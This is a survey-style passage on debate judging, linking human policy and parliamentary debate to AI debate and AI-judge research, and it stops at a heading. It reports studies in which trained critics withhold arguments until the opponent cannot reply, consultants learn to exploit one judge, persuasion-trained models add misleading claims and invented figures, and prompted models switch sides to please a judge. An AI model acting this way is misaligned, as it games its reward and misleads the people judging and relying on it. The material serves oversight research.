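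A good reason to treat dropped arguments as conceded is that the rule leaves less room for judges' bias. A judge who instead decides that an unanswered argument was too weak to matter is relying on personal opinion, which may favor one side. *The "Dirty Slate"* (2005), a Texas Tech University thesis on parliamentary debate, found signs of political bias in both tournament results and surveys.

Some leagues let the judge decide how much an unanswered argument matters. *Team Policy Debate Judge Reminders and FAQs* (2025), from the Christian debate league NCFCA, advises judges not to expect an answer to every argument, since debaters have limited time and may reasonably skip a minor point to deal with a major one. This makes it less useful to pad a speech with minor arguments. But judges may disagree about which arguments are minor, so a debater has to guess what a particular judge will think.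 Other judges ignore an unanswered argument only if the speaker gave no reasons for it.

### Adapting to the judge

Policy judges also differ about what the affirmative team has to prove. *CX Judge Adaptation* (Edwards, 2019), a set of slides for Texas students, lists the main judging philosophies and the side each one favors. The last column is a coach's opinion.

| Philosophy | How the judge decides | Side favored |
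|---|---|---|
| Stock issues | The affirmative must win every one of a fixed list of issues, such as whether the harm is significant and whether the plan would solve it | Negative |
| Policymaker | The judge compares the plan's advantages and disadvantages, as a legislator would | Affirmative |
| Hypothesis testing | The resolution must survive every test, and the tests need not be consistent with each other | Negative |
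| Game player | Only the speaking order and time limits are fixed | Negative |
| Tabula rasa ("clean slate") | The debaters argue about which standard the judge should use | Negative |
| Offense/defense | The negative needs a positive case against the plan, because raising doubts is almost never enough | Affirmative |

The same speech can therefore succeed with one judge and fail with another. A hypothesis tester lets a negative team make attacks that contradict each other, but a policymaker may want to know which one the team believes. A team that only points out flaws in the plan could win before a stock issues judge and lose before an offense/defense judge. A team can win before a tabula rasa judge by arguing for a judging standard that suits its case, so the debaters help write the judging instruction.

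These differences matter because no one philosophy dominates. In *Judge Adaptation*, McKenzie counted 42 tabula rasa judges, 40 policymakers, 25 stock issues judges and six others judging the larger schools at the 2021 Texas state meet. McKenzie's main advice to students was that "Judges don't make wrong decisions." A debater who follows this advice defines success by the verdict, much as reinforcement learning does.

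Many judges publish their preferences in a statement called a paradigm. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Judge Paradigm Standards* (2025) encourage judges to describe their experience, how they take notes, how they feel about fast speech and jargon, and whether they value argument over style. Under the standards, judges should not promise to reward debaters for bringing snacks or quoting a favorite musician. They should also avoid absolutes. For example, judges who dislike fast speech can say they have found it hard to follow in the past, but should not threaten never to vote for a fast speaker. The association monitors paradigms and may edit or remove them.

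The University Interscholastic League (UIL) in Texas asks debate judges to rate some of their preferences numerically. UIL's *2026 LD State Judges* (2026) covers Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-against-one format about values. Judges rated their preferred speaking speed from 1 (slower) to 5 (faster). Of the first 51 judges in the alphabetical list, five chose 2, 33 chose 3, eleven chose 4 and two chose 5.

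The judges' comments show that debaters can learn little from these numbers. One judge who chose 4 also asked for a normal conversational pace. Another who chose 4 wanted speech only slightly faster than conversation and refused to take notes on anything delivered at full speed.

The judges also disagreed about dropped arguments, the ones an opponent never answers. One wrote that "dropped arguments are true arguments", though with some leniency about where in the debate an answer appears. Another warned that pointing out drops just to win makes the judge less likely to count them. A debater should therefore list everything the opponent missed for the first judge, but explain to the second why the unanswered arguments still matter.

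Publishing judges' preferences helps students who have no coach to tell them what a judge likes. The university championships' manual gives a similar reason for its creation, which is that unwritten norms had put talented newcomers at a disadvantage. Corbit objects that students then prepare for the judge instead of the topic. AI models may do something similar, as Carro and colleagues found when they described a judge to their models.

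### Lay judges and penalties for jargon

Competitions can discourage fast speaking by using judges who cannot follow it. In 2003, the National Forensic League, which oversaw school debating in the United States, adopted Ted Turner Debate, which it later renamed Public Forum. The league "strongly encouraged" community judges for the event but did not bar any type of judge, according to minutes in its magazine, Rostrum (2003). Under NSDA's *Public Forum Debate Ballot*, debaters should be clear to a "non-specialist citizen judge", like a member of a jury.

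A judge who takes few notes will not notice that a team failed to answer the twenty-third of its opponent's forty arguments. Debaters before such a judge do better to choose a few arguments, explain them in ordinary language and remind the judge of them at the end. But a correct argument may be too complicated to explain this way. An inexperienced judge may also find it harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely delivered with confidence.

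Under the Reagan Foundation's 2026 rules, judges take the role of the average American voter and lower the scores of debaters who use debate terminology. They must use the foundation's rubric, and the debater with the highest scores wins, so the penalty can decide a debate. At the world schools championships, by contrast, judges first decide who won and must then give scores that agree with that verdict.

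A penalty for particular words is easy to apply, but it does not prevent every tactic associated with them. A debater could still make a long series of weak arguments in everyday language. The penalty could also discourage debaters from using precise terms that would be useful once explained.

Corbit argues that such reforms tend not to last. According to the dissertation, judges at first criticized fast, technical debating in their written decisions, but later accepted it and coached students to do it. Reformers founded new college leagues in protest, and the same habits appeared there. The National Parliamentary Debate Association, founded in 1991 to give less experienced students a fair chance, came to accept fast debating. The International Public Debate Association, founded in 1997 with lay judges and an emphasis on public speaking, was already in conflict over it by 2017.

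Corbit partly blames the recruitment of coaches and former debaters as judges. This is plausible, but the dissertation is a polemic built around a case study of one championship final, and it does not measure how speaking speed changed in each league over time. Baldwin similarly complained that many Lincoln-Douglas debaters had become too fast for ordinary educated listeners, but acknowledged that the evidence was anecdotal.

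Experienced judges can also judge by habit instead of by a league's rules. In a collection of *Judge Philosophies*, one judge rejects the International Public Debate Association's rules and writes, "I refuse to evaluate your delivery." A debater who practiced delivery because it was a written criterion would have practiced the wrong skill for that judge.

The same thing can happen gradually across a whole community. *DBATES* (Sen, Naven and colleagues, 2021) studied 716 speeches by 140 debaters at the 2019 North American university championships. It notes that the rules had until recently given equal weight to content and delivery, although judges had for years favored content.

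Their own results show how hard it is to work out from scores which criterion judges applied. Smiling with both the mouth and eyes correlated with lower scores when they considered facial expressions alone, but with higher scores when they also accounted for the speaker's words and voice. These correlations do not show whether smiling more would have changed any judge's mind.

### What former debaters make of AI debate

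*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post by a former debater, responds to recent AI research in which critics trained by reinforcement learning came to save their most valuable criticism for the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Policy debate deals with this problem by forbidding new arguments in the rebuttal speeches, and the affirmative team speaks last. The post suggests trying similar rules with AI, along with cross-examination. It also says that AI debaters whose speeches are limited in length might develop compressed, inhuman language, just as human debaters learned to talk fast.

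Ethan Elasky, a former Lincoln-Douglas debater who now studies AI debate, proposed a more specific rule in reply. Each side would have to set out its whole case at the start, and any later argument would have to respond to something new. The judge would need prompting or training to enforce this. Alternatively, a debater could give up some of its reward for another round to answer a last-minute claim.

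The world schools championships use a milder penalty that might also be worth testing. If a team's final main speaker successfully answers an argument that earlier speakers could have answered, the team gains marks for content but loses marks for strategy. This discourages delay without requiring the judge to ignore a good argument. But an advocate might still delay if the gain were larger than the penalty.

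Elasky and David Africa, a former champion debater and judge, think human debate has more to teach about how AI debate might fail than about how to make it work. Africa gives the example of debaters who misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward those phrases. Such a phrase may once have introduced a real explanation of why a policy would have a certain effect. If judges come to associate it with good arguments, debaters can gain credit by using the phrase without the explanation. Africa informally reports seeing something similar in a few AI experiments, but without published numbers.

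The comparison has limits. According to Africa, AI debaters often struggle to be adversarial because they are too eager to agree. Training them to be aggressive might make them argue harder, but it could also give them undesirable habits outside debate or teach them to exploit the judge.

Elasky points out that human debaters present their whole argument in their opening speeches, while much of the theory of AI debate concerns arguments too large to write out in full. In that theory, debaters explore only one branch of the argument, as in Demski's example of adding up a list of numbers. A rule requiring a complete opening case would limit AI debate to questions whose full argument fits into a speech. Elasky allows that the first practical uses may be limited to such questions anyway.

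Human and AI debaters also learn under different conditions. A student might take part in a few hundred debates. Judges explain their decisions and coaches help interpret them, so a student can learn from one defeat that a judge disliked a tactic. A model in training can take part in far more debates, but it may get only a score from each. It could find tactics that a student would miss because they are too strange or help too little.

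Students also have reputations. One who invents evidence may have to face the same judges and opponents next month. A model usually carries no memory from one training debate to the next, so its only penalty for a lie is whatever the current judge deducts.

Human judges vary, which also makes it harder for debaters to specialize in exploiting one judge's mistakes. A Texas student preparing for the state meet could not know whether the judge would be a policymaker or a tabula rasa judge, so the safest tactics worked on both. The advocates that Kenton and colleagues trained had the same judge throughout. An unchanging judge does, however, avoid the cycle that Corbit describes, in which successful debaters become judges and reward the tactics they used to win.

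## Do AI judges apply the criteria they are given?

Human judges sometimes replace a league's criteria with their own, and a few say so openly. AI judges can also depart from their instructions but can't be relied on to admit it, so researchers test them by changing the instruction and comparing the verdicts. The verdicts should stay the same if the new instruction means the same as the old one, and reverse if it means the opposite. A judge that fails the first test is too sensitive to wording, one that fails the second is not sensitive enough to meaning, and a judge can fail both.

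Most of these tests use models that judge single answers or pairs of answers, not debates.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 AI judges on 880 items that people had already labeled. Each item came with two instructions that differed only in wording. For example, one pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both to be answered yes or no.

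Counting how often the two verdicts differ would overstate the effect of wording, because a judge may also answer differently when it gets exactly the same instruction twice. This can happen even when a developer turns off the randomness in the model's choice of words, because the systems that run it can introduce small variations. Each judge therefore saw every item four times, twice under each wording. The cost of rewording is

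agreement when the instruction is repeated − agreement when it is reworded.

Meta's Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence ratings every time an instruction was repeated, but only 66.8% of the time when it was reworded, so rewording cost it 33.2 percentage points. The averages across judges were smaller:

| Task | What the judge decides | Items | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 250 | 18.1 points |
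| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct | 250 | 5.7 points |
| Preference | Which of two responses is better | 130 | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | 250 | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treated a loss of two points as large enough to matter in practice. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, so seven models from one company provide less evidence than seven independent ones. After allowing for this, the researchers could be confident that the loss exceeded two points only for coherence and factuality.

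About 59% of the loss for coherence comes from the five-point scale. Merging the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the average loss from 18.1 points to 7.4. A judge choosing among five ratings has more chances to change its rating slightly, and most of the changes were by one step on the scale.

The subtraction can also hide a judge's inconsistency. In one run, DeepSeek's V4 Flash repeated its own coherence ratings only 63.0% of the time and agreed across wordings 62.8% of the time. The difference is only 0.2 percentage points because the judge was already so inconsistent that rewording could do little to reduce its agreement further. Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded cases with repeat agreement below 90% from the averages.

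Repeat agreement also depends on how the judge is run. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its coherence ratings 99.8% of the time when it received items one by one, but 68.4% of the time when software for running AI agents gave it the same items in batches of fifty. A developer who tests a judge one way and trains with it another way may therefore misjudge how consistent its ratings are during training.

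The study included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing. In an earlier version, which the researchers withdrew, one instruction accidentally swapped the meanings of the two answers, so judges that followed it correctly looked inconsistent.

### A rating scale turned upside down

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept a rubric's definitions and reversed only the numbers attached to them. The usual scale ran from 1 (worst) to 5 ("excellent"), and the reversed scale ran from 1 ("excellent") to 5 (worst). An answer that earned a 4 on the usual scale should earn a 2 on the reversed one. Subtracting the reversed rating from 6 makes the two ratings comparable.

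The test covered seven judges and five benchmarks, one of which used a ten-point scale. In 34 of the 35 combinations, a judge's scores agreed less between the two scales than between repeated runs on the usual scale. The difference in agreement was more than two points in 30 combinations.

Two judges that rated summaries show why the repeat is necessary:

| Judge | Agreement across the two scales | Agreement when repeating the usual scale | Cost of renumbering |
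|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 80.8% | 97.7% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 81.9% | 86.2% | 4.2 points |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) Most of GPT-5.4's inconsistency existed before the scale was renumbered, while renumbering caused nearly all of Gemma's. The first column doesn't show this distinction, so the judges look equally reliable there.

Six of the seven judges did best when they rated whether a summary's claims matched the source text, and worst when they rated its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge relies less on habit when it can check a criterion against a text, but there are exceptions. Safety criteria, for example, were among the most affected even though they were fairly explicit.

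Renumbering the rating scale can change which answers win. On one benchmark, it changed which AI system came first for two of the seven judges. Training that used those ratings as rewards could therefore favor different answers depending on which end of the scale meant "excellent".

### Verdicts that survive a reversed criterion

A judge that keeps giving 5 to excellent answers after the rubric has redefined 5 as poor is applying the usual meaning of the scale instead of the rubric. Bagaria and colleagues saw something similar when they reversed their health criteria. The verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of the answers by Google's Gemma 7B and 32.2% of those by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged both sets of answers, so the gap does not reflect a difference between judges.

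In most of the failures, the judge ruled that the answer met neither the original criterion nor the reversed one. This happened with 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of Llama's. The judge may simply have tended to answer no.

Another possibility is that some of the reversed criteria were not exact opposites. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor, and the reversed version requires it to advise against it. If an answer never mentions doctors, a judge is right to fail it on both. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand, but this kind of mistake is easy to miss.

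Bagaria and colleagues also did not measure how often the judge changed its verdict when its input stayed the same, although they ran their models at a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness. Random changes make a judge look worse than it is in a test of rewording, but here they probably made it look better, because any change of verdict counted as the expected one. The judge may therefore have responded to the reversed criteria even less often than the figures suggest.

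A second experiment kept the criterion fixed and had another model write two answers, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. This avoids the problem of rubric opposites that are inexact. Of the 493 pairs, the judge told the answers apart correctly in 186, got them the wrong way round in 88, and gave both the same verdict in 219. Some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but probably not enough to explain a success rate of 38%.

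Both experiments used the same small judge, so they show that a judge can fail this badly, not that most do.

### Standard, strict and evidence-first instructions

Developers often change an instruction because they want different verdicts. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, gave five judges pairs of answers under three instructions:

- The standard instruction was to choose the better or correct answer.
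- The strict instruction added that an answer with any material error of fact, or any material failure to follow the request, should lose.
- The evidence-first instruction was to check the facts and the request internally before choosing.

One pair of answers responds to a request for an eight-character password. One has ten characters and the other has eight, so the second should win under all three instructions. In other cases the strict instruction could properly change the verdict, for instance when the more useful answer contains one material error and the other contains none. A changed verdict is then a sign that the judge is following its instructions. If both answers contain a material error, the strict instruction doesn't determine which should win.

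Ba and colleagues did not report how accurate the judges were under each instruction, so their study cannot show which instruction works best. They asked whether a verdict that changes with the instruction, or with the order of the answers, is more likely to be wrong. They combined these changes with two measures of the judges' uncertainty into a risk score. When a wrong majority verdict was compared with a right one, the wrong one had the higher score 65% of the time on one benchmark and 63% on the other. The best alternative methods reached 64% and 60%, so unstable verdicts are at most a weak warning of error.

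The judges also had to answer with a single letter, without writing anything first. This gave them little opportunity to check the evidence before their verdict, which may have limited the effect of the evidence-first wording.

### Judges of debates

A debate judge also has to decide how far to believe the advocates, and some AI judges do this better than others. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about science and technology. Reading the debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% and GPT-5.2's from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

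Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps some judges and not others. They used 976 programming problems, with hidden tests as the ground truth, and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, each with one correct grid of colored cells. They prompted all the models and trained none of them on the verdicts.

After the proposer writes a solution and the critic takes a side, each makes two speeches. They speak simultaneously in each round, so neither can see the other's speech for that round before giving its own. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the speeches, and rules on whether the solution is correct. The consultancies used the same solutions, so only the arguments could change the result.

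A judge that approved everything would look accurate whenever most solutions were right. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure called macro-F1. For each type of solution, correct and incorrect, they calculated

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For incorrect solutions, P is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified, and R is the share of incorrect solutions that the judge rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 values for correct and incorrect solutions. If 75% of solutions were correct, a judge that approved every solution would be 75% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 43 out of 100.

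The advocates in each pairing were copies of one model, and the judge was a weaker one:

| Problems | Advocates | Judge | Solved alone by advocate / judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself, consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
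| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges and made no measurable difference to the last two. The judges' ability does not explain the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles and gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve most of the programming problems and gained almost nothing.

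Elasky and colleagues propose that debate works only if two conditions hold. The first is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but debate still failed in two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the judge had nothing to gain from listening to it.

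Second, the judge must check a critique's claims rather than just summarize them. The last column of the table shows how often the judge did its own checking, such as tracing the code or constructing a test case, in a sample of its correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did this in 82% of the sampled consultancies but only 31% of the debates, where a critic had already spoken.

In one debate, the proposer's program had to build a tree with a requested total, but it accepted totals too small for any tree to have. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge reran the examples from the problem statement, saw them pass, and approved the program. With a critic, the judge read the critic's argument about the smallest possible total, derived that total itself, and invented a three-node test that the program failed.

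In the other debate, the critic correctly told the gpt-oss judge that the proposer's program failed when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table of test results in which the program had a special rule for zero, though no such rule existed. It then declared the critic mistaken and approved the program with 99% confidence.

These conditions fit the results, but the evidence for them is limited. Both conditions failed in the same two of only five pairings, so the study can't show whether the failure of one alone would be enough to spoil a debate. Claude Opus classified the judges' behavior, and no person checked its labels. The drop from 82% to 31% is too large to be sampling error, but the exact percentages could be inaccurate.

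### Four clauses that told the judge to be skeptical

The judges' original instruction contained four clauses intended to make them careful. Judges had to work through an example before ruling, treat the proposer's defense of its own solution as biased, and mark a solution wrong only if they had a specific failing input. When in doubt, they were to lean toward "correct".

The gpt-oss judge's instructions required verification, but it checked for itself in only 31% of the sampled debates.

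The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a different problem. Elasky and colleagues looked at debates in which both advocates correctly said that the solution worked, and the judge agreed after the critic's opening but reversed its verdict after the full debate. In these debates, the judge tended to invent its own counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. In one case, it claimed that a program would overwrite the last item in a list by writing to position −1, although the line directly above prevented this. It then traced the same example twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

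Elasky and colleagues suspected that the clauses were "licensing rather than constraining" these inventions. They removed all four and had the judge rule again on the same transcripts. They also tried both instructions with a larger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the advocates:

| Judge | Instruction | Consultancy | Debate | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
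| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

(The advantages come from unrounded scores, and the last is small enough to be due to chance.)

Without the clauses, debate's advantage halved because the smaller judge did much better in consultancy, while its score in debate hardly changed. The original instruction had handicapped consultancy, which made debate look more useful than it was. The change barely affected the larger judge, perhaps because it was already good enough at assessing solutions alone.

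The explanation about invented counterexamples is plausible but incomplete. Elasky and colleagues found these counterexamples in debates, but removing the clauses helped mainly in consultancy. They also removed all four clauses at once, so it is unclear which one caused the harm. The requirement for a specific failing input was presumably meant to protect correct solutions, but a judge that already suspects a bug can meet it by making up an input.

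The simpler instruction is not better for every judge. It lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in debate from 78.7 to 73.2, partly because the share of its verdicts in an unusable format rose from under 1% to 13%. The removed clauses had apparently also been helping that judge format its verdicts. Developers therefore can't assume that a judging instruction will have the same effect on a different model.

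### What such judges would teach an advocate

None of these studies trained advocates on the judges' verdicts, so any conclusion about training is an inference. It assumes that when judges apply a different criterion from the written one, advocates learn the one the judges apply.

Random inconsistency in a judge's verdicts would probably only slow the advocates' learning. But rewording an instruction can shift verdicts consistently, so a judge could reward different arguments under two instructions that their author meant to be equivalent.

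A judge that is insensitive to meaning weakens the reward for doing what the rubric asks. Suppose the pairs of answers in Bagaria and colleagues' second experiment were attempts by a model in training. The answer that satisfied the criterion would score higher in 186 of the 493 pairs and lower in 88, a net advantage in 98 pairs, or about 20%. A perfect judge would score it higher in every pair. The incentive to satisfy the criterion would therefore be about a fifth as strong as the rubric's author intended, and a modest bias toward something else, such as longer answers, could outweigh it.

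In a debate, a judge that summarizes critiques without checking them gives the critic little reason to find real errors. The critic that correctly pointed out the failure at zero would have received no reward for it.

Even the gains from debate could mislead a developer, because a judge that simply believed a more accurate critic would also score well in a test with prompted models, where the critics made few false objections. A critic trained to win could learn to exploit that trust. How often the judge checks for itself, which Elasky and colleagues measured, may therefore matter more in training than it did in their experiment, where the critics could not learn from the judge's mistakes.

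## What do advocates learn when they are rewarded for convincing an audience?

The vaguest criterion a developer can give an advocate is that whoever convinces the audience wins. The advocate then learns to say whatever that audience finds convincing, true or not. In 2024, two research groups found that debaters who were better at convincing a judge also made the judge more accurate. But in a 2025 experiment, models trained to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users usually became more deceptive.

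The audiences had different tasks. In the 2024 experiments, the judge tried to pick the correct answer, and a debater benefited when the judge picked its answer. The shoppers only said what they would buy, and the voters only said whom they would support.

### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. This setup imitates the situation debate is meant for, where a judge has to rely on advocates who know more.

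Each debater defended an assigned answer for three rounds, in speeches of up to 150 words. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

This design helps the debater with the correct answer, because the story usually contains a passage that supports it and the program confirms that the passage is real. The other debater has to make real passages support a wrong reading, which is harder but possible. In one debate in a later experiment with the same kind of story, the question is why a family is traveling together. One debater says the family wants to settle new planets and quotes a character's plans for a community there. The other says the family wants to make money and quotes the grandfather boasting about a hundred million dollars. Both quotations are genuine, so the judge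 has to decide which one answers the question.

To make their debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 32 versions of each speech. A second model, which like the judge could not see the story, chose the version it predicted the judge would like best. This selection favors the same kinds of speech as training on verdicts would, but it does not train the debater.

With 16 versions of each speech, the judges' accuracy was:

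| Judge | Question only | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also compared 20 debaters of different strengths. The more often a debater won against the others, the more accurate the judge was when that debater argued against a copy of itself. Greater skill helped on both sides but more on the correct one, even though the model that chose the speeches was not told which answer was correct.

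The stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while the weaker debaters were more likely to make quotations up. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the debater with the correct answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

The AI judges did not always follow their instructions. They sometimes believed unverified quotations, and they preferred longer arguments even when these were worse. Khan and colleagues therefore imposed strict word limits. Without them, an advocate trained on these verdicts could raise its reward by writing more.

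### Why better consultants did not help

Consultants in the same experiment had the opposite effect: the more persuasive they became, the less accurate the judge was. Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let *a* be the share of consultants with the correct answer whom the judge believes, and *b* the share of consultants with the wrong answer whom the judge believes. If consultants argue for each answer equally often, then

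consultant's win rate = (a + b) / 2

judge's accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2.

A trick that raises *a* and *b* equally lets the consultant win more often without making the judge any more accurate. If the judge believes every consultant, accuracy is 50%. In a debate between two copies of a model, a trick that works equally well for both sides gives neither an advantage. The judge becomes more accurate only if greater skill helps the correct side more than the incorrect one.

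Khan and colleagues found that *b* rose faster than *a*. They suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The judge also agreed too readily, siding with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. By the formulas above, a judge that agrees with 90% of consultants can be right at most 60% of the time.

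Arnesen, Rein and Michael dealt with this problem in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which used the same kind of hidden story. They fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them argued for the correct answer.

They then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. Training made the model more likely to write the speech with the higher reward, and never used the correct answers. The consultants went through similar training without an opponent.

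The debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by four percentage points. The consultant's win rate rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. By the formulas above, the judge must have become about 14 percentage points more likely to believe the consultant, both when its answer was right and when it was wrong.

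The debaters and consultants also learned to use quotes differently. During training, the number of quoted words rose by 96% in the debater's speeches and fell by 70% in the consultant's, although the second figure is uncertain because the amount varied widely. Almost all (98%) of the material the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

Arnesen and colleagues then had a different judge, GPT-4o, assess the same models. The two judges' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants. Apparently, the debaters had learned to argue in ways that work on judges in general, while the consultants had partly learned what worked on one judge, a mild form of judge hacking.

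### Shoppers, voters and readers who cannot check

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

The audience was GPT-4o mini playing 20 characters, some of them from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like. The characters saw only the messages, so they could not compare a pitch with the product description, and nobody asked them whether a message was accurate.

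El and Zou used two training methods. In the first, the model writes two messages from the same source, and training makes it more likely to write the one that most of the audience prefers. The second does the same but also trains the model to predict what each character in the audience thought of both messages. A character might say, for instance, that a detail about materials made a pitch more appealing.

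Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages against their sources. It looked for misleading sales claims and, in the campaign statements and posts, for figures that did not appear in the source. The results for the second training method were:

| Task | Model | Audience choices won against the untrained model | Problem | Messages with the problem, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.9% → 1.3% |
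| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In another, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80.

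The percentages in the paper's summary sound more dramatic because they are relative to low starting rates. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different ways of training Llama, and the one that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

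Deception also can't explain most of the gain in sales. GPT-4o found misleading claims in only 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches. Even if those pitches had won every time, they would have added at most 1.3 points to the model's share, which rose by 5.9. The rest could have come from a more appealing style, for example. The misleading claims may have been a side effect that the audience couldn't punish.

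El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading sales claims rose again for both models and both training methods, and so did populist language in campaign statements, such as "take back" and "the system is broken". But unsupported figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and in social media posts they became less common in three of the four cases. The kind of dishonesty that training encourages therefore seems to depend on the audience.

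Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). El and Zou treated these as 925 independent choices, although they came from only 38 people judging 49 products, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest. Like the simulated shoppers, these people chose between two descriptions and did not check their accuracy.

The experiment may also miss some harmful tactics. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) points out that rewarding a model for influencing people could encourage it to coerce them or exploit their weaknesses. A message can do either without containing a false statement.

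### Choosing the side the judge will like

An advocate that can choose its side may find it easier to agree with the judge than to change the judge's mind. Carro and colleagues found that prompted models, when given a description of the judge, often switch to the side the judge seems likely to favor. The description had a statistically significant effect in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as consultants, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent.

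The models were instructed to convince the judge, so switching sides was a sensible way to follow their instructions. It does not show that they had changed their minds.

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, with instructions to decide "which debater presents the more convincing case" and which side was right. The models won more often when they argued for their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to rate the arguments against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

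Carro and colleagues tentatively explain this by comparing it to human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories. A reader could mistake elaboration for quality. The researchers are unsure whether the comparison applies to AI models.

A simpler explanation is that the two judges were answering different questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say which side was right, and it may have relied heavily on its own opinions. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, it chose the same side of each question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Many of the questions were moral ones that AI models probably agree on, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam, so a model arguing for its own view was probably often arguing for the judge's view too. GPT-5 compared the arguments on particular qualities, so its opinion of the two sides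 may have mattered less. A model defending an unpopular side may also need more examples to make its case.

If so, telling a judge to pick the right side and telling it to reward clarity and evidence could reinforce opposite arguments from the same debates. The experiment can't confirm this, because Carro and colleagues used a different model for each judge and did not train any debaters.

The order of speeches affected the verdicts too. When the debaters took turns, the judge favored the one who spoke second in five of the six pairings. A judge like this would give advocates another reason to save their best points for the last turn.

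### People and AI models as judges

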